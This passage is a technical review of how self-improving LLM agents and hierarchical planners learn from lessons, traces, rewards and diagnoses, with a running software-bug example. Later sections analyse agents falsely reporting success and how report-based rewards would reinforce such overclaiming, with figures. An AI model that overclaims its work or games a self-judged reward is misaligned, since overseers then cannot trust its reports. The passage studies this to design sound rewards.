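Three annotators compared a sample of lessons with the traces they came from to see what went wrong. Depending on the model, system and environment, between 19.7% and 43.8% of updates credited steps that had contributed to the failure. In one case, the agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It spent 20 of its 30 steps checking drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and ran out of steps while looking for the lamp. In its lesson, the agent praised the systematic search and advised future agents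 to check every container of one type before moving on to another.

Other lessons misidentified the cause of the failure (24.6% to 53.2% of updates) or distorted a correct observation (19.5% to 35.1%). One shopping agent correctly noticed that it had to leave the results page before starting a new search, but recorded a rule to always leave the results page, which would stop it from opening a product. Between 23.0% and 43.2% of updates contained harmful instructions. One instruction was for a customer-service agent to transfer the customer to a human after three unsuccessful explanations. In two later runs, the agent followed this rule and failed before trying all the possible repairs, although it might have failed anyway.

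The agents made these mistakes even though they had the full trace. A strategic model might do worse if it is told only that the agent searched systematically. But it may have the advantage of being told whether the task failed, which these agents had to judge for themselves. Zhao and colleagues tested this advantage by showing Qwen3.5-27B the official verdicts, including which requirements it had missed. Performance on new tasks improved, but the gains were limited. Letting the model go back and investigate the failed task for ten more turns also helped only a little.

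When the researchers kept only lessons that people had checked and found correct, repair improved modestly in all five set-ups. On new tasks, however, four of the five did no better than with no lessons, because the correct lessons were too closely tied to the steps and conditions of the original task.

Qwen3.5-27B improved more on new tasks when it learned only from successful runs than when it learned only from failures, and a mixture generally gave smaller gains than successes alone. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because a success shows how useful actions fit together into a complete procedure, whereas a failure shows what went wrong. However, the successes came from tasks that the model had already solved in all three attempts, so the comparison does not separate the effect of better runs from the effect of easier tasks. The mixture also drew its successes and failures from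 different tasks, so it did not test contrastive reflection.

When a task has produced only failures, a strategic model can try to get a success by assigning the task differently, which a lone agent cannot do. If splitting a bug among several agents keeps failing, the software company can give the whole bug to one agent. If that agent fixes it, the strategic model has a success and a failure on the same bug and can compare the two assignments.

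### Whether agents use the lessons they retrieve

A correct, general lesson is useless if the model ignores it. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026), a second study by the same group, Zhao, Wang and colleagues tampered with agents' stored experience and measured whether their performance changed. If replacing a lesson with nonsense doesn't change performance, the agent was probably not relying on the lesson's content.

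The researchers altered two forms of experience: traces of past runs and written lessons. They emptied the traces, shuffled their steps, or replaced them with traces from unrelated tasks. They emptied or garbled the lessons, replaced them with remarks such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion", or filled the space with meaningless symbols. They ran these tests on ExpeL and three other systems, with tasks ranging from household chores to competition mathematics.

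Altering the traces usually lowered scores much more than altering the lessons. G-Memory, a system in which several agents share a memory, provides the clearest example. Running on Qwen3-235B in ALFWorld, it scored 78.4 with its memory intact. Its score fell to 47.8 when the researchers replaced its curated example traces with unrelated runs, but only to 77.6 when they replaced its lessons with symbols. The pattern persisted in newer models. GPT-5.2 fell from 75.4 to 47.0 when the researchers shuffled the steps in the traces that the agents had collected themselves, whereas garbled or irrelevant lessons had only small or inconsistent effects.

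To test whether agents neglect lessons only because traces are more useful, Zhao and colleagues also studied ReasoningBank, which stores only lessons. Removing the lessons reduced success on all four groups of web tasks, but agents did almost as well when irrelevant or meaningless text replaced them. The researchers suspect that agents respond partly to the presence or style of a block of advice, regardless of its content. They also measured how much each part of the prompt influenced the Qwen3 models' output. Lessons had little influence in any layer of the network, while the record of the current task dominated the later layers.

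Lessons and traces mattered even less on questions that the model could answer from its own knowledge. With ExpeL and Qwen3-32B, accuracy on one set of multi-step questions was 62% without alterations and between 63% and 65% with each one.

Agents may have followed the lessons even though the success rate did not change, because good lessons may have helped on some tasks while bad ones hurt on others. In the study, agents failed some web tasks with lessons that they had completed without them. For Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, 61% to 87% of these failures happened because a lesson distracted the agent from its goal, so the agents must have been following some lessons.

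One published example of this harm is doubtful. A customer asked how much refund to expect for an order cancelled in 2022. An agent with lessons followed advice not to open the order's details and gave an amount that the evaluation marked as incomplete. An agent without lessons answered $365.42, which the evaluation marked as correct. But another example in the same paper dates that order to May 2023, so it cannot have been cancelled in 2022. A model judged success and failure in the ReasoningBank tests, and here it seems to have accepted a false success. The main comparison between traces and lessons does not depend on this case, but the case shows that a study of lessons can have the same measurement errors as the systems it examines.

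If planners treat lessons as these agents did, the successful subgoal sequences in H²R's store probably contributed more than the insights stored with them. A strategic model would then do better to store a concrete example with each lesson. For the bugs that span several files, the example could be one assignment that worked, with its instructions and test results.

### How agents compare with people

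*Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) compared the moves of people and self-evolving agents over repeated games to see whether experience changed the way they made decisions, which success rates do not show. The study used three games in which an obvious move is often a poor one. In a small version of Othello, beginners like to flip as many discs as possible, even when this leaves them with fewer good moves later. In CircleCat, where the player builds walls to trap a cat, the obvious choice is to block the cell nearest the cat, although a wall further away may close off several escape routes. In Four in a Row, players tend to extend or block the most visible line.

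The main measure compares the player's move *a* with the obvious, or greedy, move *g*. A solver, a search program or a scoring rule, depending on the game, rates every legal move, and a formula converts the ratings into shares *P* that add up to 1. The measure is the average over all moves of

*P*(*a*) − *P*(*g*)

If the greedy move has a share of 0.2 and the player chooses a move with a share of 0.5, that turn contributes 0.3. A player who always makes the greedy move scores zero. A second measure is how often the player chooses a better move than the greedy one, counting only positions where the greedy move is clearly worse than the best available move.

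People shifted fairly steadily from greedy moves to moves whose benefits came later, while the agents' gains were noisy and often temporary. Guo and colleagues conclude that current self-improvement methods still have limited ability to turn experience into lasting changes in behaviour. False reports probably don't explain this, because the agents were learning from games they had played themselves.

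The software company could test its strategic model similarly. The greedy choice would be the arrangement with the most reported fixes, and the company could count how often the model avoids it when checked results favour another.

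## Training the strategic model's weights on tactical results

Agents often ignore the written lessons in their prompts, as Zhao and colleagues found when they replaced lessons with nonsense. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by changing the strategic model's weights. The model then makes successful kinds of assignment more often, without retrieving or reading lessons.

A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and the training program compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. The program then adjusts the weights to make decisions from above-average attempts more likely and those from below-average attempts less likely. *MAS-Orchestra* (2026) applies GRPO to a strategic model. For each question, the model proposes several ways of organising the agents, and each proposal receives a reward of 1 if the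 final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the software company's strategic model writes eight different sets of instructions for fixing the login bug, and two of the resulting repairs pass the official tests. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, the average reward is 0.25, so the two successes score 0.75 above average and the six failures 0.25 below. Training makes instructions like the two successful ones more likely. If all eight repairs had passed, or all eight had failed, every reward would equal the average and the model would learn nothing from the bug.

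Training the weights doesn't use explanations of why attempts failed, so a mistaken explanation can't distort the result, as it can when a model writes lessons. But training needs many more attempts, often thousands, each with its own reward, whereas a written lesson can come from a single pair of traces and takes effect on the next task.

### When the tactical agents are learning too

Training the strategic model is harder if the tactical agents are also learning, because the same instruction can produce different results as they change. Suppose the agents that locate faults write poor notes in January, so split assignment fails on most bugs. By March they have learned to write good notes. The January results still count against split assignment, although the same instruction would now succeed.

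Dayan and Hinton's feudal reinforcement learning separates the levels of its hierarchy with two rules, reward hiding and information hiding, which *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024) summarises. Under reward hiding, a manager rewards its subordinates for obeying even a mistaken order. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that only the top manager receives the environment's reward. Under information hiding, a manager sees the world only in as much detail as its own choices require, and does not see the tasks its subordinates set for the level below them.

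In the bug example, reward hiding lets the second agent earn its reward for repairing the place named in the note, even if the note is wrong. This keeps a wrong note from reducing the agent's reward, but it also trains the agent to repair the wrong place. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) relaxes reward hiding by training the worker on a weighted sum of the environment's reward and a reward for following the manager's goal. The manager's old results still go out of date under either version.

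*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) deals with outdated results by rewriting the instructions in them. Its system, HIRO, controls a simulated four-legged robot. Every few steps, the upper level sets a target position for the robot's body and limbs, and the lower level moves the joints and earns more reward the closer it gets. Before HIRO reuses an old result, it looks for an instruction that would make the current lower level repeat the old movements. It tests ten candidates: the original instruction, the change in position that the robot achieved, and eight random variations on that change.

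Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, used a simpler rule, which they call a hindsight action. If the upper level asked for position A and the robot ended at B, the record says that the upper level asked for B. Suppose the upper level told an untrained robot to move 4 metres east, and it moved only 1 metre:

| | Instruction in the record | Result in the record |
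|---|---|---|
| Original | Move 4 m east | Moved 1 m east |
| HIRO | Whichever candidate best explains the old movements, perhaps 1.2 m east | Moved 1 m east |
| Hindsight action | Move 1 m east | Moved 1 m east |

With hindsight actions, the upper level learns as if the lower level always carried out its instructions perfectly. It can therefore learn a good sequence of positions before the robot can walk well. But its records contain only instructions that the robot achieved, so it never learns that some targets are out of reach. Levy and colleagues added tests to correct this. For a fraction of instructions, the lower level must use its current best behaviour, without its usual random exploration. If it misses the target, the upper level receives a penalty equal to the number of actions allowed, such as −5 for five actions.

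Nachum and colleagues found that HIRO did quite well without relabelling on easier tasks, but relabelling helped significantly when the robot had to push a block out of its way or into a chasm. They also tried training the lower level first and then freezing it, so that its behaviour stopped changing while the higher level learned. Freezing beat HIRO at gathering apples, which needs much the same movements throughout, but did worse on the harder navigation tasks, where the robot has to learn new movements as it reaches new places.

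It is less clear which kind of relabelling is better. In a later revision of their paper, Levy and colleagues reported that their method significantly outperformed HIRO on three simulated robot tasks, but it had a second form of hindsight that HIRO lacked. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) reports that HIRO did better on a maze task.

Both methods require accurate information about what the lower level achieved. The simulator gives the robot's exact position, but a strategic model may have only the agent's report. If an agent was ordered to repair three files and repaired one, an accurate relabelling would record a successful order to repair one file. If the agent claimed to have repaired all three, the record would wrongly show that the original order had succeeded.

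GRPO and similar methods largely avoid outdated results by collecting new attempts for each round of training, which requires more runs. A store of lessons isn't refreshed this way. For example, a lesson that split assignment fails with the January agents will still be in the store in March unless someone tests it again.

### Separate credit for plans and actions

In *HiPER*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to make both strategic and tactical decisions. On every turn, the model writes three things: KEEP or SWITCH, a subgoal, and an action. If it writes KEEP, it copies the previous subgoal. In one household task, the model set the subgoal "find and cool a cup" and kept it while searching three countertops. After picking up a cup, it switched to a new subgoal and went to the fridge.

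GRPO would give all of these decisions the same credit, because they belong to the same attempt. HiPER gives each kind of decision its own credit, using two estimates from a second model called a critic. *V*<sub>high</sub>(*s*) is the reward the critic expects from situation *s* if the model chooses a new subgoal there. *V*<sub>low</sub>(*s*, *g*) is the reward it expects if the model continues with subgoal *g*. In simplified form, the three credits are:

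- Action: the immediate reward, plus the estimated value of the next situation, minus *V*<sub>low</sub>(*s*, *g*).
- Subgoal: the reward collected while the subgoal was active, plus *V*<sub>high</sub> at the end, minus *V*<sub>high</sub> at the start.
- Switch: (*q* − *β*) × (*V*<sub>high</sub>(*s*) − *V*<sub>low</sub>(*s*, *g*)), where *q* is 1 for SWITCH and 0 for KEEP, and *β* is the probability that the model would switch.

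In this invented example, the values are chances of success. *V*<sub>high</sub> is 0.50 when the model chooses to find a cup and 0.70 once it has the cup, so the subgoal gets a credit of 0.70 − 0.50 = +0.20. Looking at an empty countertop along the way lowers *V*<sub>low</sub> from 0.55 to 0.52, so that action gets −0.03. Once the model has the cup, switching to a new subgoal is worth 0.70, while continuing to look for cups is worth only 0.60. If the model had a 30% chance of switching, the decision to switch gets 0.7 × (0.70 − 0.60) = +0.07, and the decision to keep the old subgoal gets 0.3 × (0.60 − 0.70) = −0.03. The full method also discounts later rewards and includes later changes in value, with decreasing weight.

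This gives the model feedback at each stage, but it does not fully show whether the plan or the execution was at fault, because a subgoal's credit depends on what the current executor achieves with it. If the executor keeps dropping cups, a sensible subgoal will look poor until the executor improves.

Peng and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on ALFWorld, the simulated household, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Training ran for 150 rounds with 128 simulated environments each, or about 19,000 attempts. With the 7-billion-parameter model, HiPER succeeded on 97.4% of household tasks and 83.3% of shopping tasks. GiGPO, a strong earlier method that also compares individual steps across attempts, reached 90.8% and 75.2%. HiPER's lead was larger on household tasks that require finding and placing two objects, where it succeeded on 95.5% against GiGPO's 79.2%.

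Some of this gain comes from the prompt, which makes the model state its subgoals. Peng and colleagues tested the other methods with the same prompt, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld:

| Training method | Ordinary prompt | Subgoal prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER | not tested | 95.3% |
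| HiPER without the KEEP penalty | not tested | 76.6% |

The prompt accounts for about half of HiPER's 8.6-point lead over GiGPO. The remaining 4.2 points are uncertain because they are based on averages of three training runs whose results varied by a few points.

PPO is the closest comparison because it also uses a critic but doesn't assign separate credit for subgoals. HiPER beat it by 14 points with the same prompt. But HiPER also slightly penalizes the model each time it keeps a subgoal, to stop it from following one subgoal for the whole task. Without this penalty, HiPER scored 76.6%, below PPO, so the gain can't come from separate credit alone. A comparison with PPO under the same penalty would have shown how much separate credit adds.

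The method also depends on the critic. When the researchers replaced the 1.5-billion-parameter critic with a 0.5-billion-parameter one, success on the two-object tasks fell from 91.3% to 39.3%. A poor critic assigns credit to the wrong subgoals, and the strategic model then learns from those errors.

HiPER tests separate credit under easier conditions than those a strategic model faces. The same model plans and acts, and it sees the results of its own actions, with no report passing between the levels. The environment decides whether the task succeeded.

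### A progress score and a written lesson

HiPER learns only through its weights, while *RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses written lessons. After each attempt, the agent reads its own trace, writes a lesson, judges whether it succeeded, and gives a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the task it completed.

The score allows the agent to learn from partial progress. If *φ* is the score and *Φ* is the highest average success rate so far on that task, the agent receives a bonus of

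max(0, *φ* − *Φ*)

Suppose the agent finds the right shirt in WebShop but fails to buy it, and gives itself a score of 0.6. If its best group of attempts so far had a success rate of 0.25, it earns a bonus of 0.35. Once a group has reached a success rate of 0.75, the same partial progress earns no bonus, so the agent can't keep collecting bonuses for finding shirts without buying them.

The lessons go into a store, and the agent uses them on half of its training attempts. It chooses lessons from similar tasks by weighing their similarity against this measure of usefulness:

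*u* + √(ln *N* / *n*)

Here *u* is a running average of the agent's success after using the lesson, *n* is how often it has retrieved the lesson, and *N* is the total number of retrievals. After 100 total retrievals, a lesson retrieved once gets a bonus of 2.15, and a lesson retrieved 25 times gets 0.43. The agent therefore keeps trying lessons it has rarely retrieved, which helps it discover when a lesson it often uses is wrong.

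Zhang and colleagues tested the parts separately in WebShop with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.9% |
| GRPO with discounted returns | 74.7% |
| The same, with the progress score | 79.7% |
| The same, with lessons | 78.6% |
| Both, with untrained reflection | 78.9% |
| Both, with trained reflection | 82.3% |

Discounted returns, a different way of adding up rewards over an attempt, produced about half of the total gain without any reflection. Adding only the progress score then gained another 5.0 points, and adding only the lessons gained 3.9. Using both was no better than using the score alone until Zhang and colleagues also trained the agent to reflect. With that training, the combination beat the score alone by only 2.6 points, and results varied by up to about 3 points between runs.

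The score seems to help because it measures partial progress. When Zhang and colleagues based the bonus on success or failure instead, the success rate was 75.0%, almost the same as with no bonus. But the agent estimates its own progress, and they checked those estimates only against scores from another model, GPT-4o. An agent that overrates its failed attempts could receive bonuses for progress it did not make.

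The benefit of lessons depended on how the agent chose them. When it retrieved lessons from the most similar tasks, the success rate fell from 74.7% to 70.1%, although results varied widely between runs. GPT-4o also flagged hallucinations in 8.8% of lessons from failures and 15.1% of lessons from successes. Comparing a success with a failure, as H²R does, reduced these rates to 3.8% and 11.9%.

Training seems to have stored much of the lessons' content in the model's weights. When Zhang and colleagues removed the lessons after training, the success rate fell from 82.3% to 77.1% with trained reflection and from 78.9% to 76.8% without it. A strategic model trained this way could keep working if its store of lessons became unavailable, but deleting a bad lesson might no longer undo its effect.

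As the agent got better at shopping, its untrained reflections became less accurate, even though it had the outcome of each attempt. When reflection was trained, the agent had to judge for itself whether an attempt had succeeded, and it received the task's reward whenever its judgment was correct. If failed attempts receive zero reward, this rule gives no reward for recognising a failure, so an agent that always answers "success" scores as well as a perfect judge. Such an agent's accuracy would also rise with its success rate, so the rise in reported accuracy later in training does not show that the trained agent learned to recognise failures.

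RetroAgent's best results, 95.6% in ALFWorld and 82.3% in WebShop, are close to HiPER's, but comparisons between the papers are unreliable. For the GRPO baseline with the same Qwen model, Zhang and colleagues reported 77.3% in ALFWorld, while Peng and colleagues reported 85.4%. That gap is larger than HiPER's lead over GiGPO.

### Training a main agent with separate subagents

In a system with separate agents, the designers must decide which agents' weights to train. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes three options: train only the main agent and freeze the subagents, train them together with a shared baseline, or train each separately with its own learning signal. Freezing the subagents, as in the Kimi Team's system, is the most common option and takes the least compute. It also makes credit assignment safer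 because only the main agent changes. Applying GRPO without modification to all the agents together is unstable, according to the survey, which cites work that fixes this by normalising each agent's rewards separately.

Freezing the tactical agents keeps the meaning of an instruction constant during training, but the strategic model then learns what works with those particular agents. If the company later replaces its coding agents, the strategic model's weights will still favour assignments that suited the old ones.

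*Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) compares two rewards for a supervisor with frozen subagents. One depends only on the final answer, and the other also depends on intermediate steps. The combined reward improved the supervisor's choice of agents, its evidence, and the accuracy of the final answers. However, the supervisor received correct observations during training, so it had little chance to learn to handle mistaken reports.

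*Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025) trains both its main agent and its subagent, which are separate language models on separate servers. For each question, the system makes eight attempts, uses the main agent's rewards to update it, and saves those rewards in a shared database. The subagent's server then uses them to calculate the subagent's rewards. This is the reverse of reward hiding, because the subagent's reward depends on how well the main agent did. A subagent can therefore lose reward for a false report that leads to a wrong answer, but it can also lose reward for a good search that the main agent misused.

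*JHiMA-WebRL* (2026) separates credit for the plan from credit for the actions by running each plan more than once. One model writes several plans for each web task, dividing it into steps, and a second model attempts each plan several times. Suppose plan A succeeds in three of four attempts and plan B in one of four. Comparing the averages favours plan A. Because all four attempts at plan B used the same plan, comparing them shows which actions led to the one success.

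Trying each plan several times is a direct way to reduce uncertainty about whether the plan or its execution caused a failure. The software company could do this with bugs, but four plans with four attempts each would require 16 runs for a single bug. The repeated attempts also can't show whether a plan that keeps failing is unsound or only too difficult for the current agent.

*Cognitive Kernel-Pro* (2025) uses a main agent's subgoals instead. It normalises subgoal feedback and whole-task feedback separately, then combines them into credit for each step. *Orchestra-o1* (2026) does not run the subagents during this training. It uses a rubric and expert examples to score whether each of the main agent's decisions is valid, uses suitable tools and makes strategic sense. This takes much less computation, but it rewards assignments for looking sensible without requiring a subagent to complete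 them.

### What a single final reward leaves unjudged

A reward based on the final result tests real work, but it credits every step that led to the result equally. Suppose one agent finds the login fault, another repairs it, and a third claims to have ruled out a database problem that it never checked for. When the repair passes the official tests, GRPO makes all three assignments more likely, and if the company is also training the agents, it makes the false report more likely too.

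Over many bugs, the useless assignment should appear about as often in failures as in successes, so its credit will tend to average out. The false report's credit may average out in the same way, but that does not make false reports less likely. The reward discourages them only when they change the result, for example when the strategic model trusts a false "done" and submits a broken repair. It therefore does not penalize a false claim about something the tests don't cover.

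The problem is worse when the reward depends on what the agents write. This can happen if the strategic model assigns the reward after reading their statuses, or if another model grades their summaries without running the code. Training can then reward a convincing report even when the work isn't done.

The earlier figures for split assignment show how strong this incentive can be. If the company rewards reported fixes, raising the true success rate from 55% to 65% increases the average reward by 5 points. Leaving the true rate at 55% and raising the false-success rate from 50% to 70% increases it by 9 points. Overclaiming also reduces the gain from repairing bugs. With the false-success rate at 70%, a 10-point increase in the true success rate adds only 3 points of reward.

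Freezing the tactical agents keeps training from increasing their tendency to overclaim, but the strategic model can still learn to prefer the agents and instructions that produce the most claims of success.

The company can avoid rewarding these claims by running official tests that the agents can't edit and calculating the reward from the results. It could also compare each agent's report with the test results, which is a starting point for training agents to admit failure. If training has already favoured overclaiming by the time the company notices, it has to train the model further or go back to an earlier copy of the weights.

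## Experiments on what a report should contain

A strategic model that writes lessons or changes the harness has to work out why attempts succeeded or failed, unlike one trained on rewards alone. Its ability to do this depends on what the reports contain. Several experiments from 2026 compare options including scores, written summaries, diagnoses of individual decisions, and full traces.

In most of these experiments, a model called the proposer reads the results of many runs and rewrites the harness. The proposer stands in for the strategic model because it judges work it did not do and makes changes that affect later runs. But it does not divide or assign work, and it does not rely on the agents' own accounts, because software records the traces and a benchmark supplies the scores. The experiments therefore test how much detail a report needs, but not whether agents would report truthfully.

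### How Meta-Harness works

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, built a system that searches for better harness code. The first author is Yoonho Lee; a different Lee led the study of AI judges. The search has five steps:

1. The system runs a few existing harnesses on a set of tasks. It saves the code, scores and traces of each one in its own folder.
2. The proposer, which is the coding agent Claude Code running Opus 4.6, searches the folders with ordinary command-line tools. It chooses which harnesses and failures to examine.
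3. The proposer writes one or more new harnesses, either by editing an old one or by starting again.
4. The system checks that each new harness runs, tries it on the same tasks and saves the results in a new folder.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, the researchers test the best harnesses, usually on tasks that the proposer has never seen.

A typical search tries about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds and takes a few hours. The model that performs the tasks stays frozen, so any improvement comes from the harness. In the bug example, the strategic model would leave the coding agents unchanged and rewrite the code around them, such as the code that controls how much of the first agent's note the second agent sees.

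### Scores, summaries and traces

Lee and colleagues used text classification to compare three kinds of feedback for the proposer. The model GPT-OSS-120B received labelled examples one at a time and then classified new ones. The tasks were to predict criminal charges from case descriptions, diseases from symptoms, and the starting chemicals for a given molecule. The harness selected which examples to store and show the model. Under all three conditions, the proposer could read the code and scores of earlier harnesses. The table gives the accuracy of the harnesses the proposer wrote.

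| Feedback, besides code | Median | Best | Harnesses that beat using no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 34.6% | 41.3% | 26 |
| Scores and summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% | 23 |
| Scores and full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% | 39 |

The median harness from the search with traces was better than the best harness from either of the other searches. Adding summaries written by a language model to the scores brought no measurable improvement. Lee and colleagues suggest that the summaries may have hurt by removing useful details. The evidence for this harm is weak, because the medians were almost equal and a single lucky harness can change the best result by a few points.

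The scores do not seem to have helped much either. When the same proposer wrote each harness without building on earlier results, the median accuracy was 34.0% and the best was 44.2%. In this experiment, the proposer did no better when it was given scores or summaries.

The advantage of traces is large, but it is less certain than the number of harnesses suggests, because harnesses in one search build on each other. A good idea in an early round raises the accuracy of many later harnesses. The figures for each condition appear to come from one search, and another search might have found that idea later or not at all. The figures also measure accuracy on the tasks used during the search. On held-out examples, the harness that Lee and colleagues selected scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed one. They give no held-out results for the searches without traces.

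Traces also take up far more space. In Lee and colleagues' most demanding setting, testing one harness can produce up to 10 million tokens of logs. They estimate the figure for GEPA, an earlier method that works from written reflections on traces, at about 8,000 tokens in the largest setting its own paper considered. If each of the software company's 200 bugs left a trace of 50,000 tokens, the traces would also total 10 million. A budget of 8,000 tokens would leave 40 for each bug, enough for a sentence or two.

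The proposer reads only part of this material. In a search on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks, it opened a median of 82 files per round, of which about 41% were harness code and 40% were traces.

Text classification produced the least text of the three kinds of task in the study. A trace from a longer task contains more evidence that a summary might omit, but that evidence is also harder for the proposer to find. The comparison doesn't show which effect is larger.

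### What the traces added to one diagnosis

The proposer's log from TerminalBench-2 shows how the proposer used the traces. It started from Terminus-KIRA, a hand-built harness that scored 64.4%. In the first round, it removed stray terminal markers from what the agent saw, added a way to break out of loops, and rewrote the prompt to make the agent clean up its work. The score fell to 58.9%. In the second round, it changed how the agent confirmed that a task was finished but kept the new prompt, and the score fell further, to 57.8%.

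The proposer then noticed that both failed harnesses had the new prompt. It concluded that the cleanup instructions had made the agent delete things it still needed. When it restored the old prompt and kept only the marker and loop fixes, the score recovered to 63.3%.

The proposer could have done much of this reasoning without traces, because the shared prompt was visible in the code and the scores showed the two declines. The traces could add the mechanism by showing what the agent deleted and what happened next. Without them, the proposer might have suspected the prompt but would have had little idea what was wrong with it.

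The diagnosis could also be mistaken. All four scores match a whole number of successes out of 90 (58, 53, 52 and 57). If each harness had about 90 attempts, the two declines were only five and six tasks, which could be chance. A long trace nearly always contains something that could explain a failure, so a proposer with traces may find a convincing cause for a decline that was only chance. The agents in Zhao and colleagues' study also had full traces, and they often blamed the wrong cause.

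### A result that may not be a replication

*MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) extended this kind of search to reward safety and low token use as well as accuracy. For text classification, it reports a best accuracy of 41.0% with scores only, 34.9% with scores and summaries, and 57.0% with full traces. These results appear to confirm the earlier ranking.

There are good reasons to doubt that these figures come from an independent experiment:

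- The first and last figures are within 0.3 points of the best results in Meta-Harness. The middle one is identical to the Meta-Harness median for the same condition, although Mukherjee and Tanjim present it as a best result.
- Their searches used 50 examples, and each answer was either right or wrong. A single run could therefore score 40% or 42%, but not 41.0%, and none of the three figures is possible.
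- Elsewhere in the paper, a text-classification harness reaches 86.0% with Claude Haiku 4.5, the model they used in their searches. A best result of 57.0% does not fit with that.

Mukherjee and Tanjim give no run details or error bars for the three figures. Averaging or a different set-up might explain some of the oddities, but until someone explains them, the figures should not count as a second confirmation.

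A larger experiment in the same paper found almost no benefit from traces. Mukherjee and Tanjim compared their full system with a version whose proposer received only a single reward for each harness. They tested the resulting harnesses on 17 sets of tasks, with up to 12 models. Average accuracy was 64.1% with traces and 63.9% without. The version with traces did better on ten sets and worse on seven.

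They argue that traces matter more for safety. Three of the sets test whether a model refuses requests that are dangerous or unlawful for a particular user, such as buying spirits for someone with hepatitis, while still helping other people. The combined safety score was 0.781 with traces and 0.754 without. But this advantage comes only from the set on physical harm (75.5% against 66.7%). The version without traces scored slightly higher on the other two.

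The proposer's instructions may explain why traces helped so little. For each kind of task, Mukherjee and Tanjim supplied a file of suggested strategies and common failures, some of them taken from earlier harness searches. Their proposer therefore began with knowledge that the Meta-Harness proposer had to find in the traces. If so, traces should help a strategic model most when it meets a new kind of work and has few stored lessons.

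They did not directly test whether the files can replace traces. When they removed the files but kept the traces, the combined score fell 6% on one set of tasks and rose 20% on another. A direct test would also have required removing both.

### Diagnoses instead of traces

A proposer can also benefit from the traces without reading them, if another model first checks them for specific problems. *EnactOpt* (Feng, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that carry out household tasks and control a simulated robot arm. Its proposer edits both the written guidance that the agent follows and the code that selects what the agent sees.

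A diagnostic model goes through each run one decision at a time. It reads the result of the previous action, the full input the agent then received, the agent's next action and the result of that action. It then assesses whether the input accurately included the previous result, whether the agent used that information properly, and how the action turned out. A summariser combines these diagnoses into an account of the whole run, keeping the step numbers, conflicting evidence, suggested repairs, behaviour worth preserving and anything still uncertain. The proposer reads this account and the run's outcome but does not see the trace.

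The questions help because the same failure can require different fixes. Suppose the first agent's note names two faulty files, but the second agent repairs only one. If the harness cut the note short, the company should change the harness. If the second agent received the whole note and ignored half of it, the company should change the agent's instructions. The summary "one file was not repaired" is true in both cases, so it doesn't show which change is needed.

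After the method had learned from just 30 tasks, Feng and colleagues tested it on VLABench, the robot benchmark. Some tests used the same kind of conditions as those tasks. Others required common sense to identify the target, put the request in a longer context, or changed the textures and backgrounds.

| Harness | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 58.3% | 43.5% |
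| Improved from outcomes only | 62.1% | 41.6% |
| Improved from diagnoses | 63.8% | 55.7% |
| Improved from diagnoses, without editing rules | 56.3% | 41.0% |

The rates imply 240 tests under familiar conditions and 680 under new ones. The harness built from diagnoses succeeded only four more times than the harness built from outcomes under familiar conditions, but 96 more times under new ones. If the software company tested its strategic model only on familiar kinds of bugs, it could wrongly conclude that diagnoses were not worth having.

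The diagnoses did not help without the editing rules, which require the proposer to state what each edit changes, which feedback supports it and what existing behaviour it should preserve. With the diagnoses but not the rules, both scores were slightly below those of the starting harness, although the differences were small enough to be chance. The proposer evidently needed a disciplined way to use the feedback as well as better feedback.

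EnactOpt also raised the success rate from 66.1% to 92.7% in ALFWorld and from 72.3% to 95.7% on a household planning benchmark. GEPA, starting from the same harnesses, reached 83.2% and 86.9%, but Feng and colleagues did not give the methods equal computing budgets or test a proposer that could read the traces. Their results show that detailed diagnoses can be much more useful than outcomes, but not how they compare with the traces.

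### Summaries for the next decision

*Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (Chong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing whole searches cannot isolate the effect of feedback. A small difference in an early round changes what the model tries next, so the searches diverge for reasons that have little to do with the feedback. This criticism applies to the comparisons in Meta-Harness, MoMHa and EnactOpt.

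Chong and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the current program fixed at each round and changing only the feedback. They studied models that repeatedly improve CUDA kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors, and checked whether the next version compiled, gave correct results and ran faster than a baseline. They repeated the experiment ten times on a suite of kernels.

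The feedback came from a debugger, a code analyser and a profiler, which measures where a program spends its time. A model could summarise their output, and a planner then wrote a plan for the next version.

Summaries consistently helped two weaker models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder-30B, produce successful programs. Two stronger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3-235B-A22B, gained less, and less consistently. Chong and colleagues suggest that summaries make feedback easier to read, which helps less when a model can already handle the raw feedback.

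All four models did better with summaries and a separate plan than with summaries alone. When the researchers randomly reassigned the feedback used for planning so that it no longer matched the program, every model did worse. A strategic model could have the same problem if it attached an agent's report to the wrong assignment.

The three tools were also more useful together than their separate contributions suggested. The code analyser helped programs compile, and the profiler helped them run faster, more so in later rounds. The debugger added very little by itself but helped when combined with the other two. If the company dropped part of a report because it seemed useless alone, it might lose information that the strategic model needed to interpret the rest.

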